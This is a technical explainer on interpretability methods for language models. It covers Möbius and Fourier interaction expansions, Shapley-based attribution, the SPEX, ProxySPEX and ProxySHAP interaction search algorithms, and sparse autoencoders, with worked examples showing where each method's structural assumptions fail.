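# What interpretability methods miss when model behaviour depends on dense, high-order interactions

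## Interactions, order and density

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a trained neural network produces its outputs. Most of the networks discussed here are large language models, which read text and assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An explanation normally identifies the words in the prompt or the components inside the network that mattered. But parts also matter in combination, and each added part doubles the number of possible combinations, so nobody can check them all for a prompt of ordinary length. Interpretability tools therefore begin with a structural prior, an assumption about the form of the answer that researchers make before looking at the model. They may assume that effects add up, that few parts matter, that the important combinations are small, or that large combinations build on smaller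 ones. Such an assumption makes the search feasible if the model's behaviour has the assumed form. Otherwise, the tool still returns an explanation, but it can leave out most of what drives the output.

The effect of one word in a sentence can depend on another. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) tests this with a version of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The model scored "Her acting never fails to impress" at +0.98, but the score fell to −0.96 when "never" was hidden. On their own, "never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect, while the pair had a strong positive one.

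An interaction is an effect of several features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Its order is the number of features that take part, so "never" with "fails" is an interaction of order two. (Many papers say "degree" for order. Others use "order" for the number of other features visible while a pair's interaction is measured, a quantity better called context size.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 0 when neither word is visible, −1 when only one is, and +1 when both are. The separate effects sum to −2 and the actual score is +1, so the interaction is 3. An additive attribution explains the model by giving each feature one score and predicting joint effects by summing. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, borrowed from cooperative game theory, which divides each interaction equally among its members. Each word therefore gets −1 plus half of 3, or +0.5.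 These scores sum to the correct total, but they make "fails" a positive word and predict +0.5 for a review with "never" hidden, where the model gives −1. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports the same distortion for the real sentence, where methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails".

### Masks and the value function

To measure interactions, researchers hide some of the input's features, which can be words, sentences, whole documents or image patches, and run the model again. A mask specifies which features to keep, and a neutral placeholder replaces the rest. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The sequel truly elevated the original", where the mask that keeps words 1, 2, 5 and 6 hides "truly" and "elevated". With $n$ features there are $2^n$ masks.

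The value function $f(S)$ assigns one number to each run, where $S$ is the set of features kept. For a classifier, this number is usually a logit, the raw score the network computes for a class before converting scores to probabilities. For generated text, researchers often measure how probable the model's answer to the full prompt remains when the prompt is masked.

An interaction depends on the model, the prompt, the masking method and the value function together. Suppose two words each multiply the odds of a positive verdict by four, starting from even odds. If the value function is log-odds, which *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses for language models, the two effects add exactly and there is no interaction. If it is probability, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 with either word and to 0.94 with both. Adding the two effects would give 1.10, so the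 same model now shows a negative interaction. The masking method also matters because the network may react differently to different placeholders. Lou and colleagues substitute a baseline vector meant to carry no information, while others use a special token or blur part of an image.

### Two ways to write the same function

The value function is a table of $2^n$ numbers. It can be rewritten in two standard ways as a sum of contributions from subsets of features. Both are exact and have unique coefficients.

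The Möbius expansion builds the table out of AND functions:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} I(T),\qquad I(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,f(R).$$

The coefficient $I(T)$ contributes only when every feature in $T$ is visible. For a pair, the formula on the right is $f(\{1,2\})-f(\{1\})-f(\{2\})+f(\emptyset)$, which gives $1+1+1+0=3$ with the invented scores above. For larger subsets, the formula likewise starts with the score when all of $T$ is visible and removes, with alternating signs, everything that smaller subsets already account for. Economists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, illustrate them with an image classifier that recognises a dog's face from three patches. Hiding any one patch removes the entire joint contribution of the three.

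The Fourier expansion uses parity functions instead:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,f(S).$$

In the Fourier representation, every subset $T$ contributes to the output for every mask. Its coefficient is added when the mask keeps an even number of the features in $T$ and subtracted when it keeps an odd number. This is a less natural way to describe a sentence, but it makes the variance simple to calculate. The sign patterns of different subsets, called parity functions, are uncorrelated across all masks, so the variance of the model's output over uniformly random masks equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, excluding the constant term $F(\emptyset)$.

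That fact makes faithfulness, or $R^2$, easy to interpret. Faithfulness is the usual measure of an explanation's quality, defined as the share of variance in the model's output, over a stated distribution of masks, that the explanation predicts. If an explanation keeps some Fourier coefficients and drops the others, its $R^2$ over uniformly random masks is the sum of the squared non-constant coefficients it keeps, divided by the same sum for the full model. In the two-word example, the coefficients are −1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for each word and 3/4 for the pair. The best additive explanation keeps the two single-word terms and reaches an $R^2$ of 2/11, about 0.18.

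AND functions lack this property because they overlap. Whenever features 1, 2 and 3 are all visible, so are 1 and 2. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, point out that this overlap rules out the standard techniques for recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Möbius coefficients are also more sensitive to noise. Suppose every model output carries an independent random error of variance $\sigma^2$. A Fourier coefficient averages all $2^n$ outputs, so its error has variance $\sigma^2/2^n$. A Möbius coefficient of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, which gives an error variance of $2^k\sigma^2$. This is why the SPEX search method uses Fourier coefficients, even though phrases in a sentence look more like ANDs.

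### An AND and a parity, worked by hand

Here are two value functions over three features. The first is an AND, where $f$ equals 1 when all three features are visible and 0 otherwise. The second is a parity function, where $f$ equals +1 when the number of visible features is even and −1 when it is odd.

The AND's only nonzero Möbius coefficient is that of the full trio, which is 1. Every smaller subset has a coefficient of 0 because it and all of its own subsets score 0. Each Fourier coefficient is a sum over the eight masks, and only one mask has a nonzero score, so every coefficient is +1/8 or −1/8.

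The roles reverse for the parity, which is itself one of the Fourier building blocks. The trio therefore has Fourier coefficient 1, and every other subset has 0. The parity's Möbius coefficients come from the alternating sum. A single feature gives $f(\{1\})-f(\emptyset)=-1-1=-2$, and a pair gives $1+1+1+1=4$. For the trio, all eight signed terms are −1, so the coefficient is −8.

| Size of subset | Number of subsets | AND, Möbius | AND, Fourier | Parity, Möbius | Parity, Fourier |
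|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1/8 | −8 | 1 |

As a check, the parity of three visible features should be −1, and the Möbius column gives $1-3\cdot2+3\cdot4-8=-1$.

The pattern holds at any size. An AND of $k$ features is one Möbius coefficient, or $2^k$ Fourier coefficients of size $2^{-k}$. A parity of $k$ features is one Fourier coefficient, but its Möbius coefficients are nonzero on every subset and their size is $2^{|S|}$ for a subset $S$. The conversion formula that Kang and colleagues give in *SPEX* covers both cases:

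$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T).$$

A function is sparse in a given basis if a few coefficients carry nearly all of it, and dense if very many are needed. Erginbas and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a function is $s$-sparse when at most $s$ coefficients are nonzero. Experimental papers use the looser one because measured coefficients are rarely exactly zero. Under either definition, the AND and the parity are each sparse in one basis and dense in the other, so a claim that a model's behaviour is dense is incomplete unless the basis is specified.

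The largest order with a nonzero coefficient is the same in both expansions, but the weight below that maximum is spread differently. An AND of ten features has only an order-ten term in the Möbius expansion, while its Fourier weight centres on order five. Some Fourier weight sits at order one, so an additive explanation of an AND of $k$ features reaches an $R^2$ of $k/(2^k-1)$ over random masks, which is 0.43 for three features and about 0.01 for ten. For a parity of two or more features, the $R^2$ is exactly zero.

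Hierarchy also depends on the basis. A function is hierarchical when its important interactions come with important interactions among subsets of their members, so that a search can climb from small combinations to large ones. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues measure this by listing the largest Fourier coefficients and computing, for each one, the fraction of subsets made by dropping a single feature that are also on the list. The three-feature AND has eight Fourier coefficients and scores 100%. The parity has only one, at order three, and scores zero, so a search that climbs from below finds nothing at orders one and two to suggest checking order three. In the Möbius basis, the parity is hierarchical and the AND is not.

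A simple function can be dense in both the Möbius and Fourier bases. An OR of $k$ features, which equals 1 when at least one of them is visible, has $2^k-1$ nonzero Möbius coefficients and $2^k$ nonzero Fourier coefficients. It arises whenever a prompt repeats the same evidence. Lou and colleagues add OR terms to the dictionary alongside the ANDs, which reduces this function to a single term. The expansion is then no longer unique, because every subset has both an AND and an OR term, and many different sums give the same function values. The fitting procedure therefore searches for a sparse sum.

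A high-order peak in a Möbius spectrum, which shows how coefficient size is spread over orders, is weak evidence of high-order computation because random numbers produce a similar peak. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, switched the blocks of two image classifiers on and off in every possible pattern. They found that the squared Möbius coefficients, summed by order, peak at order five in the network with eight blocks and at order ten in the one with sixteen. If random numbers replaced the measured outputs, the expected sum at order $k$ would be proportional to $\binom{n}{k}2^k$, which peaks at orders five and six for eight blocks and at order eleven for sixteen. Yan and colleagues also warn that the spectrum does not measure how well the terms reconstruct the output.

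An explanation can also have a high $R^2$ while omitting an important interaction. An AND of twenty features equals 1 on about one uniformly random mask in a million, and each of its Fourier coefficients is smaller than a millionth. If the rest of the output varies on an ordinary scale, omitting this AND barely lowers $R^2$. On the full prompt, where all twenty features are visible, the AND may still decide the answer.

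### The size of the search

With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, about 3.9 million subsets of size four and 75,287,520 of size five. There are about $10^{30}$ subsets in total. With 1,000 features, roughly the number of words in a page or two of text, there are more than eight trillion subsets of size five.

Without some assumption about structure, no method can determine the function from fewer than all $2^n$ runs of the model, one for each mask. If even one mask is untested, changing its score gives a second function that agrees with every measurement but differs in every Fourier coefficient by $2^{-n}$ times the size of the change. The search algorithms that reach hundreds or thousands of features do so by assuming sparsity and low order, and some also assume hierarchy.

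### Where interactions occur

The same mathematics applies to features other than words. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes interactions among the features of an input, among the examples in a training set, and among the components inside a model. For training examples, $S$ is the set of examples kept, and each evaluation of $f(S)$ requires training a new model on that set. For instance, either of two near-duplicate pictures of a horse might be dispensable as long as the other is kept. The discussion below covers only input features and internal components, and the components require some new terms.

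Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer adding its output to the running total at every position. The last step converts the final vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input. They change with every prompt, while the weights are fixed after training.

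Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current token's vector. One head might copy a name from earlier in a sentence to the place where the model has to produce it again. Butler and colleagues studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B for *ProxySPEX*. This open model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, so there are about 178 million possible groups of three heads.

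Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the second main part of each layer, operates on one position at a time. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and adds the result back along a fixed direction. The nonlinearity is one source of interactions. If two inputs each fall short of a neuron's threshold but together exceed it, they have a joint effect that neither has alone. Attention is another source, since it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If a network only added and rescaled, and the value function was one of its raw outputs, its inputs would not interact.

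Ablation applies masking to a model's internal components. A researcher removes a component's contribution and measures the change in output. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero. Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads, using the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions as the value function. Alternatives replace the output with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a different prompt, so that later layers receive inputs closer to their usual ones. Both expansions apply unchanged, with $S$ now the set of components left intact.

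Testing parts one at a time can miss interactions between them. Suppose either of two heads can supply the name that the model needs. Ablating one changes nothing because the other still works, so both heads would appear irrelevant in a table of single ablations, even though ablating them together destroys the behaviour.

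## What attribution and interaction search assume about inputs

Tools that explain a model through its inputs run the model a limited number of times with some input features masked. They then fit a surrogate, a simpler function that predicts the model's output from the mask, and take the explanation from the surrogate. A tool's findings are limited by which terms its surrogate may contain and how it searches for them. The simplest surrogates have one term per feature, while the most flexible allow terms for larger combinations of features, as long as only a few of those combinations matter.

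### One score per feature

An additive surrogate predicts the output by adding up the scores of the visible features:

$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i.$$

LASSO, LIME and SHAP all fit this formula to masked runs, but they weight the masks differently. LASSO is a linear regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$. The penalty sets many scores to exactly zero, so LASSO assumes both that effects add up and that few features matter. Butler and colleagues use LASSO, fitted to uniformly random masks, as the additive baseline for ProxySPEX. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) also uses LASSO but gives more weight to masks that hide little of the input, so its scores describe the model's behaviour near the original prompt.

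SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates Shapley values. To compute the Shapley value of feature $i$, start with everything hidden, reveal the features one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output changes when $i$ appears. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

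where $N$ is the full set of $n$ features. The factor in front of the bracket gives every size of $S$, from 0 to $n-1$, the same total weight. No other scoring rule satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $f(N)-f(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output scores zero.
- Linearity: adding two value functions adds their scores.

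The exact average requires all $2^n$ masks. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, instead fits an additive surrogate to a sample of masks. The surrogate must match the model exactly on the full prompt and on the empty one, and the squared error on a mask with $\ell$ visible features has weight $1/\bigl(\ell(n-\ell)\binom{n}{\ell}\bigr)$. If every mask is included, the fitted scores equal the Shapley values. Masks that keep very few or nearly all features get the most weight. With 100 features, the masks that keep a single feature have about 25 times the total weight of the masks that keep fifty.

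Now take the parity function over four features. Revealing a feature always reverses the sign of the output, which falls by 2 if an even number of features was already visible and rises by 2 if the number was odd. Before feature $i$ appears, 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others may be visible, and these sizes have equal weight:

$$\phi_i=\tfrac14(-2+2-2+2)=0.$$

The Möbius coefficients give the same answer. Feature $i$ belongs to one singleton (coefficient −2), three pairs (4 each), three triples (−8 each) and the full set (16). Dividing each coefficient equally among the features in its set gives feature $i$ a total of $-2+3\cdot\frac42-3\cdot\frac83+\frac{16}4=0$. Every feature therefore scores zero, even though toggling any one of them reverses the output on every mask. A zero score does not show that a feature is irrelevant, although the dummy axiom guarantees that irrelevant features score zero.

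The zeros divide the credit correctly. The output is +1 whether all four features are visible or all are hidden, so the total credit is zero, and because the features are interchangeable, each gets an equal share. The scores do not measure how much each feature influences the output.

Changing the regression weights does not make an additive surrogate fit well. Over uniformly random masks, the best additive surrogate is the constant 0, with an $R^2$ of zero. KernelSHAP also returns a constant, but it must match the true value on both extreme masks, so the constant is +1. It is therefore wrong by 2 on half of all masks, which gives an $R^2$ of −1, worse than predicting the average. SHAP's $R^2$ is also often negative in the language-model tests of Kang and colleagues. LIME's weighting can produce nonzero scores. In the extreme case, where only the full prompt and the four masks that hide one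 feature get any weight, every feature scores +2. That surrogate is right about single deletions, but when two features are hidden it predicts −3 instead of the true value, +1.

The parity is one case of a general rule. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split any value function into an odd part, which changes sign when every visible feature becomes hidden and every hidden one visible, and an even part, which stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In Fourier terms,

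$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

Every Fourier coefficient of order two, four or six therefore drops out of the Shapley values, however large it is. In the "never fails" example, the pair has the largest coefficient, 3/4, but each word's Shapley value of +0.5 comes entirely from its own coefficient of −1/4. A parity of three features does affect the Shapley values, giving each feature a score of −2/3.

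More accurate estimation cannot recover the even part, and the newest estimators are designed to discard it. Many implementations already run each sampled mask together with its complement, which improves accuracy. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this pairing works by separating the odd part from the even part. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only Fourier terms of odd order and has the best average rank of eleven methods on eight benchmarks. *ShapleyOG* (2026) applies the same restriction to a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model for interpolating between measurements.

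### All combinations up to a fixed order

The natural extension is to give pairs, triples and larger groups their own scores. Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, introduced, replaces the additive surrogate with

$$\hat f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell}E(T),$$

where $\ell$ is the largest order allowed. It fits the scores $E(T)$ by the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP and requires the same exact match on the full and empty prompts. With $\ell=1$, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

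Once $\ell$ exceeds one, the four axioms no longer determine the scores, and different indices can give very different results. Tsai and colleagues give an example with eleven people working on a task. A team of fewer than two achieves nothing. In larger teams, each person adds 1 and friction between each pair subtracts 0.2, so the full team produces $11-0.2\cdot55=0$. Faith-Shap with $\ell=2$ gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the rule. The Shapley-Taylor index, an earlier proposal that satisfies the same four axioms plus one more, gives zero to every person and every pair. It scores individuals only by what they achieve alone, which is zero here, and the total left for the pairs is also zero.

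An order cap also changes the surrogate's values for the interactions it includes. Faith-Banzhaf, a variant of Faith-Shap, weights all masks equally, and its surrogate is the Fourier expansion with every term above order $\ell$ removed. It returns no interactions for a parity of $\ell+1$ features. For an AND of six features and a cap of three, it returns 41 nonzero interactions: +3/16 for each feature, −3/16 for each pair and +1/8 for each triple. The Möbius expansion contains none of these, only a single sixth-order term with coefficient 1, which the cap excludes. The surrogate still reaches an $R^2$ of 0.65 over random masks, but on the full prompt it predicts 0.66 where the true value is 1.

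Listing every candidate interaction in advance takes a lot of computation because the number of terms grows roughly as $n^\ell$. With 20 features, there are 21,700 terms for interactions of up to five features. Standard benchmarks for these indices stop at around 20 features. Kang and colleagues could run fourth-order versions only on inputs of up to 15 features, third-order versions on up to 31, and second-order versions on up to 63. At these sizes, they often get a more faithful surrogate by applying LASSO directly to the Fourier terms, which do not overlap as ANDs do.

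### SPEX

SPEX assumes that the value function is sparse in the Fourier basis and that its large coefficients have low order. It then chooses masks that let it identify those coefficients without a list of candidate interactions.

SPEX's masks can be pictured as the settings of $b$ switches, each wired to a random half of the features. Flipping a switch hides its visible features and reveals its hidden ones. SPEX runs the model on all $2^b$ masks and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs, which gives $2^b$ numbers rather than $2^n$. Each number, or bin, is the sum of many of the original coefficients, an effect called aliasing. The bin for a set $T$ depends on which switches connect to an odd number of its members, and all sets with the same pattern share a bin. With 100 features and eight switches there are 256 bins, which normally hold $2^{92}$ coefficients each. If the function is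 sparse, though, nearly all of these coefficients are close to zero, and many bins are singletons, meaning they contain only one large coefficient.

SPEX builds on an earlier algorithm for sparse signals. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015) illustrate it in *SPRIGHT* with four features and four nonzero coefficients: 2 for {2}, 4 for {2,3}, 1 for {1,3} and 1 for {1,2,3,4}. They take two subsamples. Subsample A varies only features 3 and 4, and subsample B varies only features 1 and 2.

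| Wiring | The set contains | Coefficients in the bin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | neither 3 nor 4 | {2} | 2 |
| A | 3 but not 4 | {2,3}, {1,3} | 5 |
| A | 4 but not 3 | none | 0 |
| A | both 3 and 4 | {1,2,3,4} | 1 |
| B | neither 1 nor 2 | none | 0 |
| B | 2 but not 1 | {2}, {2,3} | 6 |
| B | 1 but not 2 | {1,3} | 1 |
| B | both 1 and 2 | {1,2,3,4} | 1 |

The coefficient of {2}, which is 2, is alone in its bin in wiring A. Subtracting it from the bin in wiring B that totals 6 leaves 4, the coefficient of {2,3}. Subtracting that 4 from the bin that totals 5 leaves 1, the coefficient of {1,3}. Each solved coefficient can leave another alone in its bin, and the process continues until no bin has exactly one unsolved coefficient.

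To determine which bins are singletons and which sets they contain, the algorithm repeats the runs with a shift, which reverses the visibility of a chosen group of features in every mask. A shift multiplies the coefficient of $T$ by −1 if the group contains an odd number of $T$'s members and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A shift can therefore change only the sign of a singleton bin. The bin with {2,3} and {1,3} goes from 5 to 3 when feature 1 alone is reversed, so it must contain more than one coefficient. The bin with {2} becomes −2 when feature 2 alone is reversed and stays at 2 when any other feature is reversed, which identifies its set as {2}.

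Shifting one feature at a time takes $n$ shifts, and a single wrong sign gives the wrong set. SPEX instead takes its shifts from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. A BCH code appends check bits to a message of $n$ bits, each recording whether some group of message bits contains an odd number of ones. A decoder can repair up to $t$ wrong bits. In SPEX, the message bits mark which features belong to $T$, and the signs of the shifted bins supply the check bits. The decoder starts from an all-zero message plus the measured check bits, so each member of $T$ counts as an error to repair, as does each sign that noise has reversed. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds when the order of the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. The code needs only about $t\log_2 n$ shifts.

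SPEX uses three independent random wirings. It tries to decode every bin, and it accepts a set only if the set belongs in that bin and its expected sign pattern closely matches the measured one. It then averages the estimates of each coefficient across wirings, subtracts the average from every bin that contains that coefficient, and tries to decode the bins again. This exchange between bins and coefficients is called message passing. The surrogate is the sum of all the Fourier terms SPEX finds.

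The number of model calls is roughly

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot\log_2 n,$$

where $C$ is the number of wirings. With the settings that Kang and colleagues use ($C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$), the formula gives about 25,500 calls for 100 features. The real count is 31,488, because BCH codes come in fixed lengths and each wiring also needs an unshifted run. The same settings take 43,008 calls for 1,000 features, so longer inputs add little to the cost. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can go in parallel.

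Denser functions require more model calls. If too many large coefficients collide, no bin contains just one (a singleton), and the decoder cannot start. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) explains, for an earlier version of the method, that the decoder can also stop partway, when every remaining bin contains several coefficients. Li and colleagues prove that three wirings suffice when each has at least 0.4073 bins per nonzero coefficient, provided that the coefficients lie at random positions and the decoder always recognises a singleton. Under those conditions, 256 bins per wiring can handle about 628 coefficients, and about a fifth of the bins start as singletons. With 2,560 coefficients, the expected number of singletons across all three wirings is about 0.35. Adding a switch doubles both the number of bins and the number of model calls.

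Real value functions have a long tail of small coefficients, which add noise to every bin and reverse some signs. Kang and colleagues report that the original form of SPRIGHT failed on every problem they tried, and that SPEX can fail without underlying sparsity.

An interaction above order five fails for a different reason. With $t=5$, decoding works only if the interaction's order plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. An interaction of order three can be decoded with two wrong signs, but one of order six cannot be decoded even with perfect measurements. SPEX also retries the decoding with its least certain signs reversed, which helps with noise but does not raise the order limit. A coefficient it cannot decode stays in its bins and interferes with the others there. Raising $t$ to ten would roughly double the number of calls, so recovering high-order interactions is practical if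 there are few of them.

SPEX easily recovers the four-feature parity, even among 100 features, because the parity has only one nonzero coefficient, of order four. An AND of twelve features is much harder to recover. Its 4,096 Fourier coefficients are all the same size and usually spread evenly over the 256 bins, sixteen to each, so no bin holds just one.

Even a correct list of interactions can be hard to interpret. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a "persistent semantic gap" in SPEX. The evaluation of SPEX compares Boolean combinations of features with human annotations that only list the relevant text. Overlap shows that SPEX found the relevant text, but not that people would combine it in the same way.

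### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX replaces the designed masks with random ones and relies on an additional assumption, hierarchy. It works in four steps.

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and run the model on each one. Butler and colleagues use between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees that predict the output from the mask. A decision tree repeatedly splits the masks by whether a particular feature is visible, and predicts a constant at the end of each path. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, each one fitted to the error that the earlier trees leave.
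3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep only the largest, typically about 200.
4. Optionally, refit the surviving coefficients to the original runs by regression. Butler and colleagues keep the refitted values if they predict held-out runs better.

The conversion in the third step is exact and needs no further model calls. Suppose a tree has one split, with value $a$ when feature $j$ is hidden and $b$ when it is visible. Its Fourier coefficients are $(a+b)/2$ for the constant and $(a-b)/2$ for $\{j\}$. For a larger tree, the algorithm applies the same rule at each split, working from the leaves up. It averages the matching coefficients of the two branches, then assigns half their difference to the same set with the split's feature added. A set can receive a coefficient only if all its members appear on one path, so tree depth limits the order of the interactions. Butler and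 colleagues try depths of three, five and unlimited.

Hierarchy matters because the trees are greedy. At each point, the fitting procedure chooses the split that reduces the error most right away, without looking ahead to what later splits might achieve. Consider the staircase function

$$f=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,$$

where each $x_i$ is −1 if feature $i$ is visible and +1 if it is hidden. Its Fourier terms are {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}. Splitting on feature 1 separates masks with an average of +1 from masks with an average of −1. Splitting on any other feature leaves both averages at zero, so feature 1 wins. Among the masks with $x_1=1$, the function is $1+x_2+x_2x_3$, and feature 2 now stands out in the same way. After that split, feature 3 does too. Each term points to the next.

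With $f=x_1x_2$ alone, every first split leaves two averages of zero, so features 1 and 2 look no better than the other 98. Each shows a signal only after the tree happens to split on the other. For a parity of four features among 100, a path must include three of them by luck before the fourth shows any signal. Three random splits do this about once in 40,000 tries. An ensemble has many paths, but a path that includes the three features by luck covers only an eighth of the masks.

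Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, turn this argument into a theorem. Their condition is the merged-staircase property, which a function has if its nonzero Fourier terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one feature that no earlier term contains. If a function of a few relevant features lacks this property, greedy trees keep a substantial error unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the total number of features. The number of samples needs to grow only with the logarithm of that total when the function has the property and its coefficients do not cancel in special ways. The negative result also covers random forests and other ensembles that choose splits greedily.

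Tan and colleagues show that, with or without the property, logarithmically many samples would be enough if one could search all trees for the best fit. They assume independent binary features, each equally likely to take either value, and concede that few real datasets meet these assumptions. The uniformly random masks in ProxySPEX do meet them, so the theorem applies more directly to this use of trees than to most.

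The merged-staircase property is weaker than the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues measure. The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has the property even though it has no pairwise terms, because its last term introduces only one new feature, $x_3$. But the lower-order terms must be large enough to detect. For $\alpha x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, Tan and colleagues show that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as $1/\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. Cutting $\alpha$ to a tenth of its size therefore raises this minimum a hundredfold.

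SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore miss different kinds of interaction. An isolated parity of order five is easy for SPEX to find but close to the worst case for ProxySPEX, and Butler and colleagues confirm this weakness on synthetic functions. When the hierarchy is present, ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness.

The AND of twelve features is hierarchical, and a tree could represent it with one path of twelve splits. But only one random mask in 4,096 leaves all twelve features visible, so 5,000 masks include about one example. A better surrogate would not help, because the runs contain almost no evidence of the interaction.

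### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), keeps the boosted trees but skips the Fourier conversion, which can require computation that grows as $4^d$ for trees of depth $d$. Each path in a tree corresponds to a condition that certain features are visible and certain others are hidden. A closed formula gives that condition's contribution to a Shapley or Banzhaf interaction, so one pass over the trees gives the exact score for any chosen set of features. This makes deep trees practical and removes the need to discard small coefficients. Without further correction, the method scales to more than 1,000 features.

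The other change corrects for errors in the trees. ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its surrogate trees, so those interactions are wrong if the trees fit the model badly. ProxySHAP can estimate the interactions in the residual (the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions) and add them to the result. If every mask were measured, the corrected scores would be exact even if the trees fit badly.

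This correction is least practical for large inputs and high orders. Its variance can grow as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of masks, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the interaction order. For 100 features, $n^{k-1}$ is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and a million for order four. Thies and colleagues found that the correction often made higher-order estimates worse, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features or when the number of masks is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. Without the correction, any set of features that never share a path in the trees scores exactly zero. If the greedy trees miss the four-feature parity among 100 features, uncorrected ProxySHAP does too.

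## What sparse dictionaries and circuit discovery assume about a model's internals

Researchers who study interactions inside a model first have to decide how to divide it into parts. Individual neurons are often a poor choice because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is then a direction across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

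### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a strength $z_i$, which the encoder computes as

$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(w_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\bigr),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, each of length 1, in proportion to their strengths:

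$$\hat x=b+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts the vectors $w_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ and the offsets $c_i$ to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The second term is the same kind of penalty as in LASSO and sets most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

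This design assumes that only a few concepts are active at any one token, that each concept has its own direction, and that concepts present together simply add. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates the last two assumptions. Some concepts may need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which a model may arrange in a circle that takes up a plane. Such a concept can still add linearly to others, with longer vectors for stronger versions of it. In that update, Chris Olah argues that additivity matters more, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional concepts, but a failure of additivity would reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights.

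The encoder adds further assumptions, which Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examine in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose a model represents weak, medium and strong versions of a property as one, two and three steps along the same direction. A ReLU latent can respond to medium and strong together, or to medium and weak together, but never to medium alone. JumpReLU, a variant that sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, has the same limitation.

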